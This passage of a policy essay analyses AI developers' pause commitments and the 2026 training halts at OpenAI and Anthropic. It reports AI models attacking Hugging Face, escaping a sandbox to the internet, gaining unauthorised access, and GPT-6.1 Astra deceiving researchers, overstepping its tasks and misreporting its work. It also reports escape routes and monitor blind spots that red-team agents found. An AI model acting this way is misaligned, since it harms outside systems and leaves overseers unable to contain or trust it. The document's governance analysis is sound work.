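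A developer can also avoid a pause by changing the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as an automatic trigger for ASL-3 and made it a reason for further tests, because it no longer believed that ability at the original threshold required those safeguards. It also extended the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six. Both changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic had warned from the start that it would have to learn as it went, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid a pause.

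### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), introduced on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what its competitors do. Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call it the most significant update so far (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one pauses while the others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

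A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer is in the lead, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if nobody pauses. If all developers pause for six months to improve their safeguards, the chance falls to 1%. If only the careful developer pauses, a careless rival overtakes it and the chance rises to 4%. Pausing then reduces the danger only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause too. But if the careful developer is a year ahead, it can pause for six months and still be in the lead.

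The argument depends on the rival being less careful. If both companies are equally careful, a lone pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a shared pause cuts it to 1%, so pausing cannot increase the risk. The developer may lose sales, but that is a different reason for carrying on. Every company can easily believe that it is the more careful one, so outsiders should want evidence of this before they accept the argument.

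Version 3.0 keeps two commitments to delay, both only for very powerful models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it will delay its own until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own safeguards are worse. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind. If Anthropic then relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with them. Where that comparison plays a major role, approval is required from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

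In 2023 Anthropic wrote that danger from other companies' models did not make danger from its own acceptable. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and said that even then it would consult governments before relaxing its rules.

The obvious objection is that a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when pausing would most hurt a company's position. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to wait mainly when waiting would do its position little harm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI developer worthless. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change concedes that people could easily have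 thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment was less binding than that of Schelling's house buyer, who bet a third party that he would not pay more than a set price. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company would lose only its reputation. The commitment was closer to the government's position in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, where people build on the plain because they expect the government to protect them later, even if it says it won't. Similarly, rivals who expected Anthropic to give way once they caught up had no reason to slow down because of its promise. In Anthropic's defence, a company that admits it will probably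 not pause alone is more useful to a hospital or government making its own plans than one that makes a promise it would break. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

### The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic moved closer to the other two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by making its promise depend on rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations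 adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it depends on a release that anyone can see, whereas Anthropic must estimate what competitors will soon build. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it does not say how many others must act or what would count as similar.

If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* called for a halt to further development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI could therefore lift the halt by specifying those safeguards itself. The framework is also voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by the EU's AI Act, describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the company's own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law.

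### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main halts of 2026 and what best explains each of them.

| Action | Written trigger | When it ended | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research models that could run code or reach the internet, July | None cited | Gradually, task by task | Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release, summer | No specific threshold | After two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
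| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | Critical level for cybersecurity | Release in early September | The threshold, at a time when the attack had already raised concern |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run, August | New requirements written during the pause | 28 August | The attack and the threshold together |
| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training, summer | None in its policy | Training pause lasted several weeks | Break-ins during its own tests |
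| OpenAI pauses frontier training, 20 September | None cited | 1 October | A model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Its own safety standards | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Results of internal tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, explains the first pauses. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release.

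The Preparedness Framework gave little guidance for the slowdown. Its thresholds measure what a model could do, while the attack revealed what OpenAI's models had done and how poorly the company had contained them. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if abilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but that commitment did not specify when to act. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the slowdown to the escape.

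### The one threshold that clearly mattered

The Astra case is the best evidence that a written plan guided a developer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI therefore cited an existing trigger and acted before it was sure the model had met it.

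The attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI a separate reason to be careful. In the same week, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI still applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra. After 7 August it also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, whereas it required such monitoring of other powerful models only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. The threshold explains why OpenAI treated Astra differently, which the attack alone does not.

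OpenAI followed the plan only roughly. Some of Astra's training and testing continued because that work already met the new security rules, while a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August. Whether this amounted to the halt described in the 2025 framework depends on whether OpenAI had specified its safeguards for the Critical level by then. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time.

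OpenAI also decided for itself when to proceed. *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests after deciding it wanted to release the model, and it did not commit in advance to a score that would have blocked the release.

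### September's pause and the cancelled model

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training escaped a closed copy of the web through a configuration error and reached the real internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The 30-minute rule would have required staff to pause that activity, but OpenAI paused all frontier training. In the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), OpenAI gave the escape as its reason and cited no written threshold.

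During the pause, OpenAI told teams of its own agents to try to break out. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines (software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on), and a method of passing messages through a processor's memory cache. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training after 11 days, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This resembles the restoration stage of a good plan, because OpenAI tested the repair before restarting. But nobody outside the company seems to have approved the restart. In a review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have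 hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's fixes when it announced the restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in public, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

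Those safety problems also make for a bad product, because few businesses want to pay for an agent that opens applications without permission and misreports its work. OpenAI might have held the model back even without a safety policy. Waiting also cost the company fairly little, since it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it, which reduced *C* in the stopping rule. A company whose current model was losing customers would have found the same test results easier to overlook.

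GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for speeding up AI development, and the company responded by increasing monitoring and tightening filters, but still released the model.

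By then OpenAI had turned several of its emergency measures into standing rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Frontier training was still taking place without live internet access. OpenAI therefore wrote much of the plan after the conduct it describes, so a future pause will be a better test of the plan than the pauses of 2026.

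### Anthropic's halts and other explanations

Anthropic's conduct is harder to match to a plan. On 14 August, according to Axios, it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two statements are compatible if the first concerned only a complete pause. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and version 3.0 contains no promise to pause for that. Anthropic therefore stopped some work without having committed to do so, six months after it dropped its earlier commitment.

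Other pressures may have mattered as much as the incidents. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made both another break-in and delays more expensive. There is less evidence that the government caused OpenAI's August slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. It would help to separate these explanations if there were minutes of the meetings where executives chose to pause, or messages from before the Hugging Face attack about what Astra's threshold would require.

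A threshold may have had its largest effect on unreported decisions, such as training a model less to keep it below the Critical level. OpenAI's posts do not describe such a decision. They do show that it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also introduced an evaluation of Astra's behaviour that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. Both changes followed the warning that Astra might be at the Critical level, so they are evidence that a threshold influenced OpenAI after a model approached it, not that OpenAI acted in advance to avoid reaching it.

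### Whether rivals would pause too

OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted 25 days, and neither covered all of its work. In November it still claimed that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. If that claim is right, a developer can pause alone for a few weeks without losing the lead, at least when its main rival is also slowing some of its work. The evidence doesn't cover a six-month pause, the kind of delay Anthropic had more reason to fear.

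Developers have also tried to change the assumption that rivals will carry on. By mid-August the leading companies had signed a letter about "pacing" the frontier. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took this to mean allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

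The careful developer in the example would pause only if these statements convinced it that the rival's chance of pausing was above two thirds. If the letter raised that chance from 30% to 50%, the expected danger from pausing would still be 2.5%, compared with 2% from carrying on, so the developer would carry on even though cooperation had become more likely. This may be why the letter produced no visible change. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and each of the later pauses was one company's response to its own problems.

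The White House Accord on Super Intelligence probably did even less to change this belief. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. The accord, which the Associated Press described as a deal to "self-police", covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could make a company more likely to notice a dangerous model, but they don't assure a developer that a competitor will wait while it fixes one. The accord is voluntary, so a competitor that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

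Restrictions on models' internet access spread between companies without a formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone, since its researchers might have to move into the data centres. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban in October. OpenAI had avoided much of the burden by building a closed copy of the web, which it was already using in September. The companies may have copied each other, or they may have reached the same decision after similar incidents.

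A pause is harder to copy because competitors can't easily see it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused because it believed OpenAI was still waiting would have lost three weeks. Evaluators inside each company could prevent this if they had permission to report when a training run stops and starts. Amodei's first step would then support his second, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grant that permission before the next pause.
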